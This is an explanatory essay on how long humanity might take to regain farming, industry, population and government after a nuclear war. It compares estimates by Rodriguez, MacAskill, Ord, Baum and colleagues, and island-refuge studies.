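In her other study, a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asks how long industry would take to return. She assumes that people have lost both industry and farming, and that no one alive remembers the world before the collapse. She expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable, because people in several parts of the world began farming independently after the last ice age.

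The industrial revolution happened only once, so she treats its timing as partly luck. She uses an exponential distribution, in which the probability that industry has appeared by time t is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/m)

The average wait for industry after farming begins is m. Her main case sets m at 10,000 years, which gives a 90% chance that the wait is between about 500 and 30,000 years. Her pessimistic case assumes that industry had only a 10% chance of appearing as early as it did. If the first wait was about 10,000 years, solving the formula for m gives roughly 95,000 years, and she uses 90,000.

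She then estimates how much faster the second attempt would be:

| Influence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover goods and materials | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9–1 times |

The low ends multiply to about 3 and the high ends to 90. Dividing 10,000 years by these factors gives her best-case range of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by them gives 1,000 to 33,000 years. The arithmetic is sound, but every input in the table is a guess.

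The guess about institutions affects the estimate most. Without that row, the best-case range becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Rodriguez reasons that laws, customs and the scientific method can outlast buildings, but she calls this very speculative. A collapse that destroys central governments might damage institutions more than anything else on the list. Her ranges are also for the average wait, and the actual wait could be much longer. If the average is 3,700 years and waits follow an exponential distribution, there is about a one in twenty chance of waiting more than 11,000 years.

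She puts the odds of an eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%. For an average wait of m years and a yearly extinction risk r, the odds are

P = 1 / (1 + m·r)

For r she uses 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural dangers. A more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000, based on our own species, lowers the chance of recovery in the pessimistic case to between 32% and 93%. That limit is probably far too high for natural dangers, but neither rate includes the risk of another war. The formula also assumes that industry always returns unless humanity dies out first, so it can't show whether a society might stay pre-industrial for good.

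Rodriguez later published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Coal, wood and scrap

The most common argument that a second industrial revolution would be harder is that the most easily extracted fossil fuels have gone. A Happier World, a video series, summarises the case made by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and leaves 80 million. He thinks the survivors would probably reindustrialise, though it could take centuries and would be very hard without accessible coal. He therefore wants people to leave the remaining coal in the ground.

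A lot of coal is still near the surface. Rodriguez notes that in 2018 one surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. But the miners had enormous machines and a railway, so the figure doesn't show that survivors could dig up the coal and move it with simple tools.

Wood could replace some of the coal. Dry wood holds about two-thirds as much energy per ton as coal, and a hectare of managed woodland might grow 5 tons a year. Matching Britain's 50 million tons of coal in 1850 would have taken about 15 million hectares of woodland, or two-thirds of the island. Charcoal would have taken at least twice as much land, because making it wastes half or more of the wood's energy. Britain could not have spared that land, but 80 million survivors in a world with 4 billion hectares of forest would have about 50 hectares each, against the 0.7 hectares per person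 that the British example requires. They would run short of labour and transport long before trees. These shortages would probably slow industry down and keep it near forests and rivers without ruling it out.

Other resources have become easier to get. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that survivors could reforge iron from old railings instead of smelting ore. He adds that they would inherit domesticated plants and animals, and proof that an advanced society is possible. Rodriguez gives the example of the precision screw. Toolmakers needed 200 to 300 years of improvements to produce the first accurate one, but anyone who salvages one from an old lathe can use it to cut more.

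### What books can't teach

Knowledge would survive in many places. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war, and books kept in dry air can last for centuries. After the Second World War, Harvard's president asked the university's librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. They dropped the plan, partly because they expected the libraries of many university towns to survive.

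A count of libraries is little help in estimating how many hold a good manual on making steel or sulphuric acid. Some skills also pass only from person to person. In a small community, skills can decline from one generation to the next, because most apprentices turn out slightly worse than their teacher and there are too few of them for an exceptional one to make up the loss. People on the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seagoing canoes. Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete and did not relearn it until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome.

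How soon people start rebuilding matters a great deal. A surviving engineer can explain a damaged turbine to apprentices, but her great-grandchildren might have only the turbine and a book to learn from. Survivors who spent their first forty years growing enough to eat could lose much of the advantage that the optimistic estimates depend on.

Disease could also reduce the number of people with the necessary skills. Survivors could do a lot to limit it with clean water, latrines, soap and a mixture of sugar and salt for treating diarrhoea, none of which requires heavy industry. But they would face many infections that early hunter-gatherers did not have, because people later caught them from farm animals. Renewed war is harder to guard against. If countries fired about half their weapons and kept the rest, as the National Academies committee thinks likely, thousands of warheads could remain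 for the next conflict.

### The case that industry might never return

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, are much less confident than Rodriguez. They think that people would very probably regain farming if they lost it, but that a loss of industry is about as likely to be permanent as not. These estimates are judgements, and they drew their probability curves by hand to show how tentative they were.

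The main reason for doubting a quick restart is that Britain's industrial revolution may have needed an unusual combination of conditions. Some historians stress Britain's expensive labour and cheap energy, while others stress the scientific culture of the Enlightenment. China, India, Greece and Rome all had advanced farming societies with large trading networks, and none of them industrialised. If the combination was rare, survivors might wait a very long time for it to recur.

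Rodriguez replies, persuasively, that by the eighteenth century ideas and goods were moving around the world so quickly that the first industrial revolution would have spread before a second could start. The fact that it happened only once is therefore weak evidence that it was improbable. She also cites historians who think that Rome, or China under the Song dynasty about a thousand years ago, came close to industrializing. Economic historians disagree about how much luck was involved, and a single case can't settle the question.

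Baum and colleagues also suggest that survivors might have only a few thousand years to rebuild industry before the next ice age. All known farming societies developed in the present warm and unusually stable period, which began about 10,000 years ago, and past warm periods lasted about 15,000 years. But they also cite projections that greenhouse gases will delay the next ice age by 30,000 to 500,000 years. If those projections are right, a lack of time is not a strong reason to doubt that industry could restart, although the climate might be too hot or too variable for good harvests.

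The main estimates of recovery are very different kinds of claim:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and Osdoby | Perhaps 40–50 years for the US economy, if it recovers at all | Judgement |
| MacAskill, as summarised by A Happier World | Recovery is likely even if 99% of people die, but could take centuries | Judgement |
| Rodriguez | 100–3,700 years, or 1,000–33,000 on pessimistic assumptions | Calculation from guessed inputs |
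| Baum and colleagues | Once lost, industry is about as likely to be gone for good as to return | Judgement |
| Ord | A 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century | Judgement |

Ord's figure covers both human extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so it is not a recovery time. It also factors in how likely a war is.

The optimistic estimates are not independent. MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her project, and other researchers used her draft before she published it. In introducing its interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, 80,000 Hours suggests that she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. If she overlooked something important, others may have missed it too.

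### What earlier collapses can show

Past societies usually collapsed slowly and within one region. Grist quotes Luke Kemp, who studies collapse, as writing that the fall of Rome "may have barely been perceptible" to a peasant in Spain. Most people in the Roman Empire grew food and could carry on once the taxes and legions were gone. A modern city would run out of food within weeks if deliveries stopped.

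Past recovery times depend on what one measures. The city of Rome regained its peak population only in the 1930s, about 1,400 years after its decline, but Europe had overtaken ancient Rome in technology long before then. The Black Death killed a quarter to a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, with little apparent harm to technology. In 2024 Philip Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to trace human populations over 30,000 years. Many declines lasted a few centuries, and societies that had suffered more of them tended to recover faster, but industrial societies have not been through repeated declines of this kind.

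Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer studied the growth of social complexity, such as larger states and more levels of government, in 23 historical cases and found that it typically took about 2,500 years. This is a reasonable guide to how long people took to invent complex farming societies, but survivors of a war would be copying something they knew was possible. Change can be very fast when outside knowledge is available. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed.

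In an older example, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries after their Bronze Age palaces fell around 1200 BC. They regained it from outside, by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the eastern Mediterranean.

Recovery time may therefore depend most on whether an industrial society survives anywhere. If one does, other countries can buy from it, copy it or learn from it, and China's 50 years is a better guide than Rodriguez's thousands of years. Her scenario, in which farming and industry disappear everywhere, is much worse than most nuclear wars seem likely to cause.

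### Islands that might keep the lights on

In a 2023 study of island refuges, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson checked which island countries could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter and compared their energy supplies, manufacturing, government and other sources of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best. Ord also thinks that New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably survive with most of their technology and institutions.

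A country can have plenty of food and still lose its industry. New Zealand exports far more food than its people eat but imports all its refined fuel. Boyd and colleagues calculated that its stored diesel would last weeks with ordinary use and months with strict rationing. In normal weather, growing enough wheat to feed the population would take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year, compared with 38.7 million for the same amount of food from dairy. A small area of canola could supply the wheat farms with biodiesel, but someone would have to build the refinery before the war. In a 2025 study, Wilson and colleagues raised a similar concern about imported medicines.

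Such an island would probably survive as a society, but for a while it might resemble a well-run country of the early twentieth century. New Zealand has only about 5 million people and can't make computer chips, most medicines or large turbines. Australia has more people, mines and factories, but its military ties to the United States make it a more likely target. The two countries would have a much better chance together if ships could still sail between them.

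COVID-19 provided a partial test of refuges. A 2022 study listed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute concludes from the experience of China and Australia that governments can protect a population by isolating it. But both countries kept importing goods while they restricted travellers. After a nuclear war, goods would stop arriving even with open borders.

### Population, technology and government

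A recovering world would regain people, technology and good government at different speeds. Population recovery is the easiest to calculate. Growing from 80 million to 8 billion would take about 460 years at 1% a year (ln(100)/ln(1.01)), about 230 years at 2%, and more than 9,000 years at 0.05%, which is closer to the pace of most farming societies before 1700. A healthy population with empty land could grow quickly, but survivors might choose to have small families, as people in most rich countries do now.

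An industrial society does not need 8 billion people, since Britain had already industrialised by 1850 with about 21 million. But modern industry is so specialised that a few million people could probably not run all of it, even with good libraries. A country might recover steel, railways and electricity within a few generations and still wait much longer for microchips. Baum and colleagues expect later civilisations to be smaller than ours, mainly because they would lack fossil fuels, but they say that nobody can be confident about this.

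No one has estimated how long good government would take to return. In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield says he thinks extinction and permanent collapse are both unlikely but possible. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's.

Baum and colleagues note that grain is easy to store, move and tax, so farming tends to support states. That would help survivors organise, but would help a warlord as much as an elected government. Whoever controlled the first working refinery or fertiliser plant would have great power over their neighbours and might face few rivals for generations. Rodriguez, by contrast, assumes that useful institutions survive and speed up recovery by a factor of five to ten. Her measure would count a brutal dictatorship with railways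 and power stations as a recovered industrial society.
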